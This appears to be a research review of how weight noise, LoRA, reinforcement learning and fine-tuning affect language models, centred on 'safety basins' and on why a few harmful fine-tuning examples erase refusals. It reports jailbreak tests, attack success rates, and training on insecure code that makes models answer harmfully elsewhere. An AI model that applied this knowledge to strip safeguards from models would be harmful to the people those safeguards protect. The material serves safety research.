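Their explanation is that random noise finds a behaviour only if a wide range of changes can produce it. To measure this range, they trained each model to show the behaviour, then varied the size and direction of the trained change and recorded how much of the effect remained. The random search never found an expert in the quarter of combinations with the narrowest ranges, but it found at least one in 17% of cases in the quarter with the widest. This is a correlation based on a modest number of successes,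 but it fits their explanation.

The search found no expert in any of the 18 models for three of the behaviours: answering in French, writing like a pirate and writing like a grumpy critic. The models' habit of answering in their usual language and tone therefore survived random noise, even when the researchers selected the copies that had changed most in the wanted direction. The search could have missed smaller changes, because a copy counted as an expert only if it scored at least 0.10 on a scale where the original model scores 0.

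Directed training changed the same habit easily. Gröger and colleagues trained one fixed vector per layer, added to the model's internal values on every input, for 200 steps on 400 examples. This raised the average score across the 18 models to 0.43 for French, 0.29 for the pirate and 0.19 for the critic. Even picking out the noisy copies that changed most would not have warned a developer that training could change the habit this easily.

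## How much random weight noise can a language model absorb?

A chat model usually keeps refusing harmful requests as researchers add random noise to its weights, until the noise reaches a level where the refusals fail, often abruptly. Estimates of that level depend on how researchers scale the noise, which behaviour they test and how they score the answers.

### How to plot a weight landscape

Nobody can draw a space with seven billion dimensions, so researchers plot a slice of it. They choose a direction d, move the weights θ along it in small steps and test the model at each step. The plot shows

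f(α) = S(θ + αd),

where α is how far the weights have moved and S measures some behaviour. For refusals, S is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Two directions give a surface instead of a curve.

The direction can be random, or it can point from one model's weights to another's. If d is the second model's weights minus the first's, α = 0 gives the first model, α = 1 gives the second, and values in between give mixtures that nobody trained.

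A random direction also needs a scale. Peng and colleagues rescale the part of the direction that belongs to each layer i:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖.

When noise is scaled to the length of each layer's weights, α = 0.1 moves every layer by a tenth of that length. Without this scaling, the same change in weights can affect equivalent networks differently. For example, if a network's output is the product of two weights, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1, but adding 0.1 to both weights changes the output to 1.21 in the first case and 2.02 in the second. Raising both weights by 10% gives 1.21 in either case.

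Chen and colleagues instead add noise of the same size to every weight. Noise of 0.003 is 15% of a weight of 0.02 but only 3% of a weight of 0.1, so converting their noise levels into Peng and colleagues' requires knowing the size of the weights in each layer.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues plotted results for four chat models, versions of Vicuna, Mistral, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 with seven or eight billion weights. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain key phrases. In all four models, the attack success rate stayed at about its original level when the weights changed only slightly, then rose almost like a step as the changes grew. The flat region, which they call the safety basin, varied in width and depth from model to model.

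In one example, LLaMA2 was asked for a tutorial on creating and spreading computer viruses. It refused at α = 0 and at α = 0.25, where the noise was a quarter as large as the weights. At α = −0.25, in the opposite direction, it began to write the tutorial. At α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, it produced gibberish.

A keyword test looks for refusals, so it counts gibberish as a successful attack. Gibberish explains little of the step, though, because LLaMA2's text stayed fluent until α reached about 0.4 in either direction. The test can also wrongly count other text as a refusal. LLaMA2's base model, which has no safety training, appeared to refuse some requests because it repeated the safety instructions in its prompt. Peng and colleagues found basins of similar shape when they used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, and a second set of requests.

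Noise can make a model safer. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a particular model's refusals. Peng and colleagues tried six on LLaMA2. Four worked on the original model, but small random changes to the weights made those four much less effective. An attacker could respond by writing prompts that work on several noisy copies at once.

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA2 and Vicuna. Training on 100 harmful examples moved LLaMA2 out of the basin over successive passes through the data. With 100 safe examples added, both models stayed about as safe as before. These runs are their evidence that fine-tuning inside the basin preserves safety, but their plot of the runs defines the basin by the attack success rate, so any model inside it is safe by definition. The idea is useful only if a basin measured beforehand with random noise can predict which models will stay safe after fine-tuning.

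### Does the VISAGE score predict harm from fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues proposed a score for this purpose, called VISAGE. It is the average of

100 − S(α),

where S is the attack success rate in percent and α is drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. They average it over three random directions, having found that using eight changed the result little. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood.

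The formula leaves out any point where every attack succeeds, so it reflects the basin's depth more than its width. Suppose one model refuses everything up to a distance of 0.1 and nothing beyond it, and another does the same with a distance of 0.4. Both score 100, but they would score 20 and 80 if every point counted. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest developing a separate measure of width.

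The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Removing the system prompt from an older version of Mistral lowered its score from 74 to 21 with no change to the weights.

Evidence on prediction comes from two small comparisons. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only two of their four models on harmful examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two others on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, an instruction dataset. The table shows attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests, and the Dolly rates come from the run on randomly chosen examples.

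| Model | VISAGE before | Fine-tuning data | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 10 harmful examples | 0.2% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 10 harmful examples | 2.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5 | 3,000 from Dolly | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.7 | 3,000 from Dolly | 3.2% | 9.8% |

In the first pair, the model with the higher score ended up slightly safer, but ten examples still removed most of its refusals. The gap between the two models was 4 percentage points after ten examples and 1.3 after a hundred. Vicuna's score is uncertain by about 4 points, since Peng and colleagues give it as 73.3 in one place and 77.4 in another.

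In the second pair, Qwen started with the higher score and the lower attack success rate but ended up less safe than LLaMA. The same happened when Bach and colleagues selected the examples with the largest gradients and when they selected those with middling gradients. They measured harm with Llama Guard instead of keywords. They also chose the range of noise separately for each model, so the models' scores may not be strictly comparable.

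Within each model tested, a lower VISAGE score after fine-tuning went with a higher attack success rate, so the score is a reasonable measure of damage already done. There is little reason to trust it to predict damage, because only four models were tested and two contradicted the prediction.

### Basins for other abilities

Chen and colleagues extended the method from refusals to general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. They found a basin for each ability in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-weight Mistral model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed exactly the same up to noise of 0.001 on each weight, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed the same up to 0.0015. Programming was more fragile, and its score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at noise of 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

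The basin for safety was about as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral. Three models that also process images had basins too, which were widest for reading text in pictures and narrower for safety and for harder reasoning.

One random direction may not be typical, so Chen and colleagues also estimated the share of random directions that leave the safety score unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report with 99% confidence that this share is more than 90% at noise of 0.01 and more than 65% at 0.02. They draw directions at random, count how many leave the score unchanged and calculate the lowest true share compatible with that count. With 100,000 draws, about 90,250 unchanged scores would be enough to establish 90%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights.

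The estimate doesn't rule out harmful directions too rare for 100,000 random draws to include, and training could still find them.

The noise level of 0.01 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the raw scores, the safety score stays unchanged only up to 0.001, and the settings for the statistical test list noise up to 0.003. The paper may use more than one scale. The estimate is good evidence that the basin is typical of random directions, but weaker evidence of how far it extends.

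### Model size and length of training

Larger models tolerate more noise. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the seven-billion-weight model's. Peng and colleagues also found a wider basin in LLaMA2 with 13 billion weights than with seven billion.

The larger model has more than four times as many weights, and each receives twice the noise, so the total noise vector is about four times as long. In any single direction, however, the noise moves the larger model only twice as far. Measuring basin size by total distance therefore exaggerates how much protection a larger model gains against a change in one chosen direction.

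Findings differ on whether longer training helps a model absorb noise. Chen and colleagues found that the basin of their 127-million-weight language model widened gradually during training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on different amounts of text, then added noise of a fixed size. The more text a model had trained on, the more the noise worsened its ability to predict text.

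Both results could be right for different stages of training. Chen and colleagues trained on roughly 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. Springer and colleagues trained the model they discuss most, which has 30 million weights, on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight. One study therefore ends near where the other begins, and a basin might widen early in training and narrow later. Neither group tested this, and they also used different kinds of noise.

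Springer and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned their small models at a fixed learning rate, those that had trained longer lost more of their earlier ability. A larger model, OLMo-1B, performed up to 3% worse after instruction tuning if its original training had used 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. A seven-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline over the same range.

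Noise tolerance also depends on the training algorithm. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares models trained with two optimisers, Muon and AdamW. As training data increased, noise of a given relative size raised the Muon models' loss more and more compared with the AdamW models' loss. A larger model trained on more data therefore won't necessarily tolerate more noise.

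### Random, fine-tuned and worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues compared the effects of changing Qwen2.5-7B's weights along random directions, fine-tuning directions rescaled to the same length, and the most damaging direction they could find. The effects ranged from almost no harm to immediate collapse.

| Direction | Safety | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random | unchanged at first, then collapses | unchanged at first, then collapse |
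| Towards the official long-context version | much like a random direction | much like a random direction |
| One pass through Alpaca | narrower basin | narrower basins |
| Ten training steps on harmful examples | collapses quickly | remain intact |
| Worst direction found | collapses at the smallest step plotted | collapse at the smallest step plotted |

When trained on harmful examples, the model quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", and its refusals collapsed while its knowledge, mathematics and programming held up. The paper's summary describes such training as moving in nearly the worst direction and destroying all of a model's capabilities, which fits poorly with this result. Moving in the worst direction did destroy all of them, but training on harmful examples came close to that effect only for refusals.

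Another of their tests confirms that moving a model's weights in one direction can quickly degrade one behaviour while barely affecting another. Earlier research had found that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues computed gradients from that dataset and from a matching set of secure code, then moved Qwen2.5-7B along each. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction than in the secure-code direction, but the general-knowledge basin was about equally wide in both. A developer who checks only general ability after fine-tuning could therefore miss a loss of safety.

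These plots show the effect of moving the weights in the direction of a training run, often much further than the run itself moved them. To match noise of 0.003 on each weight, the change to the long-context model has to be stretched to less than twice its length, and the change from the much shorter harmful run to about 3,500 times its length. Further training would almost certainly have curved away from such a straight line.

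The long-context model is also a favourable example of harmless fine-tuning, because its developer released it as a finished chat model. The plotted line therefore ends at a model that could be expected to behave well, which can't be assumed of a model fine-tuned by an ordinary user.

The worst-case plot has a related weakness. It shows that a step in some direction can devastate the model at the smallest length tested, but not how short such a step could be. If the plot uses the same steps as the raw scores for random noise, that smallest length is about 42 units, more than ten times the length of either Alpaca run.

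### A basin that is narrow in harmful directions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far a model can move in two directions before it becomes unsafe. The alignment direction runs from a base model to its safety-trained chat version. The harmful direction comes from fine-tuning the chat model on harmful data. The table shows the largest relative changes the models tolerated.

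| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a narrow safety basin. Comparing two specific directions in the same model gives a clearer picture than random noise alone. However, the long side can't be safe at every distance, because a large enough step backwards along the alignment direction leads to the base model.

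Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to movement at right angles to the alignment direction, which they infer endangers safety, but this can't be what makes a change harmful, because random changes are also nearly at right angles to it. In Llama-2, the harmful directions had an average cosine of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, and random directions had a cosine of only 0.0085 (about 89.5 degrees). Nearly every direction in a space this large is almost at right angles to any given one, and Peng and colleagues found that the same kind of model tolerates large random changes.

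Yang and colleagues' defence penalises movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. When a tenth of 1,000 training examples were harmful, it reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the intended task, sorting news stories by topic. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead didn't help. They take these results as evidence for their account of the basin, but the defence may work largely by keeping the update short, which is a simpler explanation. If the alignment direction is a single line, almost all of the update is movement away from it, so only a penalty on that movement would limit the update much.

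### Flat scores on sloping likelihoods

A basin's floor is flat partly because of how researchers score answers. Both groups let the model choose its most probable words and then marked each answer pass or fail. This score can stay constant while the underlying probabilities change.

Suppose a model starts its answer by either refusing or agreeing, and the log-odds of refusing fall from 4 to 0 as noise increases.

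| Noise | Probability of refusing | Loss on the refusal | Pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 0.018 | pass |
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.049 | pass |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | pass |
| 3 | 73.1% | 0.313 | pass |
| just over 4 | just under 50% | just over 0.693 | fail |

At a noise level of 3, the loss has risen 17-fold but the score hasn't changed. A model that always picks the likelier opening still refuses every time. Many deployed models instead pick words at random according to their probabilities. Sampled this way, this model would agree to the request about a quarter of the time. If most harmful requests have a similar margin, the model would stop refusing them at a similar noise level, which would produce the sudden edge that Peng and colleagues observed.

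Chen and colleagues acknowledge that basins appear mainly with pass-or-fail tests and that the landscape is smooth when they measure likelihood. In their small language model, loss on ordinary text had no flat region ending in a sudden jump. It rose by 0.02 with noise of 0.005, by 0.08 with 0.01, by 0.63 with 0.02 and by 3.03 with 0.03. Doubling the noise from 0.005 to 0.01 made the rise four times as large, as the formula for curvature predicts. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than the formula predicts.

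Chen and colleagues use the same point to explain why their results differ from those of Peng and colleagues, who found that scores on exam questions in mathematics, history and foreign policy changed gradually with noise instead of forming a basin. They say that Peng and colleagues measured likelihoods, whereas they themselves marked the answers that models wrote.

Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is still more than an effect of the cut-off between pass and fail. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, and nine noisy copies all refused, but in different words. The noise was large enough to change the wording of the answer but not its meaning. This supports their argument, but it is only one request. The answers they print also all open with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with" and differ only afterwards. If the opening words largely decide whether a model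 refuses, these examples are compatible with a shrinking margin at the start of the answer.

The difference matters for fine-tuning because the optimiser follows the slope of a likelihood-based loss. That loss has a slope even inside the basin, where a pass-or-fail score is flat.

Average likelihood can hide changes too. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), the researchers changed a partly trained model's weights by about 0.00001, then trained the changed and unchanged copies for another 200 steps. At a sensitive stage of training, the two copies had similar losses on held-out text, but they disagreed on the most probable next token 35.7% of the time, and 16.2% of their benchmark answers differed.

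## Do gradient updates move a network in only a few directions?

Researchers often say that fine-tuning moves a model in only a few of the billions of possible directions. They may mean that gradients point along the sharpest directions of the loss, that a model can learn a task while its weights stay inside a small subspace, or that some training methods leave most weights unchanged. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

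### Gradients and the sharpest directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured the Hessian of image classifiers during training. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, and their number matched the number of classes. A network that sorted handwritten digits into ten classes had ten large eigenvalues. When they relabelled the same digits as odd or even, there were two.

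They then measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay in the span of these top eigenvectors. This share, f, started small but came close to 1 early in training. For a wider range of networks they used a statistic that is cheaper to compute,

overlap = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖),

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. Multiplying g by H stretches each component in proportion to its curvature. If g lies among directions of similarly high curvature, Hg points almost the same way and the overlap is close to 1. For a random vector it is close to zero. In nine combinations of data and training method, the average overlap was between 0.86 and 0.99. If all the other curvatures are zero, the overlap can't exceed √f, so these figures imply that at least 74% to 98% of the gradient's squared length lay in the sharp directions.

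The span of the top eigenvectors changed little after about the first hundred steps, while the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. The top eigenvector that the researchers examined had sizeable entries in every layer, so a few directions can involve most of the weights.

Gur-Ari and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple classifier. It has two classes, the examples in each class are nearly identical, and each example consists of 1,000 numbers. The classifier has 2,000 weights, but the loss depends only on the difference between the two class scores for each of two examples. The loss is therefore flat in 1,998 directions, and the gradient lies in the remaining two. Gur-Ari and colleagues don't present this as a full explanation of what happens in deep networks.

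They suggested that learning may happen mostly in the sharp subspace. A small gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in the sharp directions, a step in those directions alone should lower the loss almost as much.

### Where the loss actually falls

Experiments contradict that suggestion. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the loss stops falling if, after a period of normal training, researchers keep only the part of each step that lies in the sharp directions. If they instead keep only the small remainder, the loss falls just as it does in ordinary training. *BSFA* (2025) scales the two parts separately and finds that scaling the sharp part hardly affects training speed, whereas scaling the rest affects it a great deal. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp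 Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same pattern when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them.

A valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor behaves this way. Suppose the loss is 50*a*² − 0.1*b*, and noise from small training batches keeps the weights about 0.01 from the floor, which lies at *a* = 0. At *a* = 0.01, the gradient is (1, −0.1), with 99% of its squared length along *a*. With a learning rate of 0.01, the part of the step along *a* returns the weights to the floor and lowers the loss by 0.005, but noise in the next batches undoes this gain. The part along *b* lowers the loss by only 0.0001 per step, but these gains accumulate and reach 1 after 10,000 steps.

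Gur-Ari and colleagues computed their gradients on the whole training set, so the alignment wasn't just measurement noise. Noise from small batches during training had already pushed the weights up the side of the valley, where even an exact gradient points mainly back down. When training switches from small batches to the whole training set at a low learning rate, the weights settle on the valley floor and the alignment disappears.

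The effect of a step also depends on the learning rate η. In a direction with curvature λ, a step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 2, the weights land equally far on the other side of the minimum, and if it is above 2, they land farther away. The same learning rate can therefore be stable in flat directions and unstable in sharp ones. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) attributes the failure of steps in the sharp directions to this difference. The part of the step in the sharp directions is still useful, since networks trained without it from the start often diverged at larger learning rates.

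The gradient's direction is therefore a poor guide to where the weights end up. In the example, b moves ten units over 10,000 steps while a stays about 0.01 from the valley floor. The gradient can keep pointing along the sharp directions without moving the weights far along them, but only while the valley stays in place. Retraining a model to give different answers to the same prompts moves the valley floor, and the weights then follow it along directions in which the old loss was sharp.

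A few directions may be enough at each step if researchers choose them by how much of the gradient lies along them, regardless of curvature. AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, ranked the Hessian's eigenvectors this way. On networks that solve physics equations, training only along the top-ranked directions matched ordinary training, provided that a search set the length of each step. The method chooses new directions at every step, so the whole path can cover many more directions than any single step.

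### Learning in a random subspace

The directions don't have to be related to the Hessian at all. Suppose a model has D weights with starting values θ₀, and training may adjust only d numbers, collected in a list z. A fixed random matrix P turns these into a change in every weight:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d for which training in a random d-dimensional subspace lets the model reach a chosen share of its normal performance, commonly 90%. Researchers find it by repeating the training with different values of d. AliAhmad and Shukla cite earlier work in which random subspaces of modest dimension were enough for many tasks.

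This is possible because a task usually has many solutions. If a good setting of 1,000 weights only has to satisfy ten independent linear equations, the good settings form a set with 990 dimensions, and a random ten-dimensional subspace will almost certainly intersect it. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of conditions that training still has to satisfy. A pretrained language model already satisfies most of what a new task requires, so fine-tuning has fewer conditions left to meet.

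As with the image alterations that Fawzi and colleagues studied, however, a search confined to d random directions out of D has to move about √(D/d) times as far as an unrestricted one. For example, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning run on harmful examples moved a seven-billion-weight model 0.071 units. An equivalent run confined to 1,000 random directions would have to move it roughly 190 units, if the formula holds over that distance. The same model mostly kept refusing harmful requests under 251 units of random noise, so the extra movement in irrelevant directions need not ruin it. Tolerance of random noise may even help a model learn this way, because the weights can move far enough for the useful part of the movement to take effect.

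### From small subspaces to LoRA

LoRA relies on the same idea that a useful update needs few adjustable numbers. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns an addition

ΔW = BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, but at r = 8 the two factors contain only 65,536. Since training adjusts both factors, LoRA can choose its own directions and doesn't need the long detour of a random subspace.

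The value of r often has little effect on accuracy. Gröger and colleagues fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, and raising r from 1 to 64 changed LoRA's average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. They also cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning succeeded when it changed only 0.01% of the weights, or only a network's bias terms and a new output layer.

Weight updates can also be simple when training doesn't restrict them. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this after reinforcement learning, which keeps only the largest rank-one part of the change to each weight matrix and enlarges it to the length of the whole change. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a model with this simplified update reasons almost as well as the fully trained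 one. Because the rank-one part is enlarged, the result doesn't show that the rest of the original update had no effect.

It also seems to conflict with Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, who found that such updates have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. But rank counts every independent part of a matrix, however small. If a change has one part of size 10 and 1,000 parts of size 0.01, its rank is 1,001, although the largest part accounts for 99.9% of its squared length.

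Only some training runs fit into a few directions. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model grades every token. About a fifth of the way through training, they found the 16 main directions of the change so far in each weight matrix and confined all later gradients to them. The distilled model did as well as it did without the restriction. The same restriction harmed a model that was learning from a large collection of written answers. That model started as a base model, so it probably had more to learn.

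### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues restricted adaptation further by freezing the models and training only one constant vector per layer. They used the same method to change the models' language and tone. The table shows the average results on the 17 tasks and the number of trainable values in one of the smaller models.

| Adaptation | Average accuracy | Trainable values in Qwen2.5-1.5B |
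|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | none |
| One vector per layer | 74.6% | 0.04 million |
| LoRA with r = 8 | 74.5% | 9.2 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.8% | all weights |

The constant vectors stayed within 1.2 percentage points of LoRA on every task. Full fine-tuning did worse under the same protocol, though it might have done better with other settings.

To find out why so little was enough, the researchers split up what LoRA does. If z is the input to a weight matrix and μ is its average over many prompts, LoRA adds

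ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The first term is constant across prompts, while the second varies. Keeping only the constant term preserved 85% of LoRA's improvement on the tasks. Removing it preserved between 61% and 84%, depending on the removal method. The constant term is therefore nearly sufficient for these tasks, but LoRA can produce most of the improvement in more than one way.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the abilities are already in the base model and that adaptation only brings them into use. A constant vector is the same for every prompt, so the frozen layers must do all the computation that depends on the prompt. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to present an answer, as it did with the noisy copies in *Neural Thickets*.

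Their hardest cases for this account are a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of word pairs, which no model could have learned beforehand. LoRA's constant term kept 74% of the improvement on these, compared with 92% on simple transformations such as copying the input. But constant vectors trained directly on the cipher and the table worked as well as LoRA. A constant shift can therefore store some new information, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already learned the answers. Gröger and colleagues count an ability as already present only if the shift also works on inputs that were not used in training.

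### How many weights each method changes

Supervised fine-tuning makes supplied answers more probable by minimising −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes the answers itself, and the loss is −A log π(y | x), where A is positive for answers that score better than average and negative for worse ones.

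Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after each kind of training. Their reinforcement learning group also included methods that learn from preferences between existing answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) with a more careful test for unchanged weights. Shen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model with both methods. The table shows the share of weights that stayed the same.

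| Study | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 6–15% | 68.5–96% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.6–18.8% | 36–92% |
| Shen and colleagues | 8.1% | 77.2% |

In Shen and colleagues' main comparison, on-policy distillation, which uses a stronger model as the grader, left 51.6% of the weights unchanged. Their supervised run took about five times as many steps as the reinforcement learning run and started at ten times the learning rate, so the gap doesn't come from the type of training alone.

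Most of the unchanged weights stayed the same because of rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format. Near 0.02, the values this format can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 is rounded away. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning runs in a 32-bit format in *RL's Razor*, the models performed the same, but the updates were no longer sparse. Zhu and colleagues found that the sparsity also largely vanished when they raised the learning rate.

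Rounding doesn't explain everything, because it hides changes in some places more than others. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When they rotated or rearranged parts of a model without altering its outputs, the overlap in those parts fell to the level expected by chance. The starting model therefore influences where reinforcement learning makes its larger changes.

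### Whether updates avoid a matrix's main directions

A weight matrix can be written as a sum of parts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each part responds to one input pattern vᵢ and produces one output pattern uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The strongest parts are the matrix's principal directions. Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning changes the weights most involved in these parts less often than expected by chance, and that it rotates the principal directions much less than supervised fine-tuning does. In one representative layer, Shen and colleagues measured rotations of more than 10 degrees after supervised fine-tuning, about 1 degree after distillation and less than half a degree after reinforcement learning.

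Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning limits how much the model's answers change in each step. If K is the largest allowed change in KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), a step along a direction with Fisher curvature λ can be at most about √(2K/λ) long. Steps can therefore be much longer in flat directions, where the curvature is low. With K = 0.01, the maximum length is 0.014 units where the curvature is 100 and 141 units where it is 10⁻⁶.

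This argument is weaker evidence than it may seem that an older disposition will survive further training. The limit applies to answers on the training prompts, and a direction that is flat for mathematics problems may be sharp for harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues also used the principal weights as a substitute for the curvature of the loss, which would have taken too much computation to measure directly. They chose those weights because earlier work had found that disturbing them badly damages reasoning.

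They tested whether reinforcement learning needs the principal weights. Training only the half of the weights most involved in the principal directions gave the worst results. Training the other half plus all small-magnitude weights, together about 70% of the total, gave results close to those of ordinary training.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, found a less clear division between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They examined 12 sequences of training and split each update into three parts: changes to the strengths σᵢ, new combinations of the existing input and output patterns, and changes involving patterns that the original matrix didn't use. None of these parts cleanly separated the two methods. In one controlled pair, the two methods produced updates nearly identical in direction and size.

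The order of training explains some of the usual difference. Developers often apply reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, when less remains to be learned. In the sequences that Qi, Tang and Zhu studied, the second update was between 0.4% and 17% as long as the total change. It was nearly at right angles to the first, although in six of 12 cases it pointed slightly backwards, by more than chance would explain. But order can't account for every case, because Zhu and colleagues include two models trained separately from the same 14-billion-weight base and matched on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 68.3%.

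Changing the strengths mattered little in most of the sequences. When Qi, Tang and Zhu removed those changes from the update, performance on mathematics stayed within 4.3 percentage points of the fully trained model in 24 of 25 cases. The exception was a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Its score fell by 20.3 points, and it often got stuck reconsidering its answer, using "wait" 172 times per answer on average instead of 46.

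### How much old ability each method erases

Shenfeld and colleagues directly compared how much a model forgets under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of versions of each method so that they could compare models equally skilled at the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics.

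Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training changes the model's answers. Suppose a model is shown an image of an even digit and any even digit counts as a correct label. Before training, it answers 4 with a probability of 60%, 8 with 20% and 9 with 20%. Reinforcement learning tends to remove the wrong answer and keep the others in proportion, giving 75% for 4 and 25% for 8. Supervised labels might instead teach the model to answer 8 every time. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence of the new answers from the old is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. They prove that the first is the smallest change that makes every answer correct.

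The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network trained on this digit task, and 71% in the language models. The training algorithm mattered less than the answers used for training. When the researchers chose supervised labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, the small network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

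Other evidence complicates this account. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a case in which reinforcement learning preserved an earlier skill better than supervised fine-tuning, even though it changed the model's output probabilities more. Reinforcement learning also preserved more of the attention heads that the skill depended on. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a penalty on changes to the principal directions reduces forgetting in models with three to eight billion weights. This penalty may also keep the model's answers closer to the original ones, so the result fits either explanation.

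### Why a small update can still break a disposition

These findings explain why fine-tuning can change behaviour with so few adjustable numbers. The model already has most of the knowledge and skill the new behaviour needs, and the update only has to change when and how the model uses them.

The number of directions an update moves in doesn't determine what else it changes. If the loss on an old disposition is shaped like the earlier example with ten sharp directions, a step along one sharp direction raises that loss 100 million times as much as an equally long step along a flat one, though both updates are one-dimensional. A step in a random direction usually changes every weight but does almost no damage.

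Sparsity, rank and the angle to a matrix's principal directions don't measure how much of an update lies in the sharp directions. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a closer measure in their small network, weighting each change by the Fisher information for the earlier task. It explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the unweighted sum of the weight changes. Accounting for which weights the old task depended on therefore helped, but the change in the model's answers still explained forgetting much better.

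None of the older tests in that comparison measured refusals of harmful requests. If refusals depend on only a few directions, a one-dimensional update could be enough to remove them.

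## Why does fine-tuning undo safety training that survives random noise?

Random noise can change every weight of a chat model without stopping its refusals, but a few steps of fine-tuning can end them. Qi and colleagues made this effect of fine-tuning widely known in 2023 with two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst score.

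| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 drills in obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
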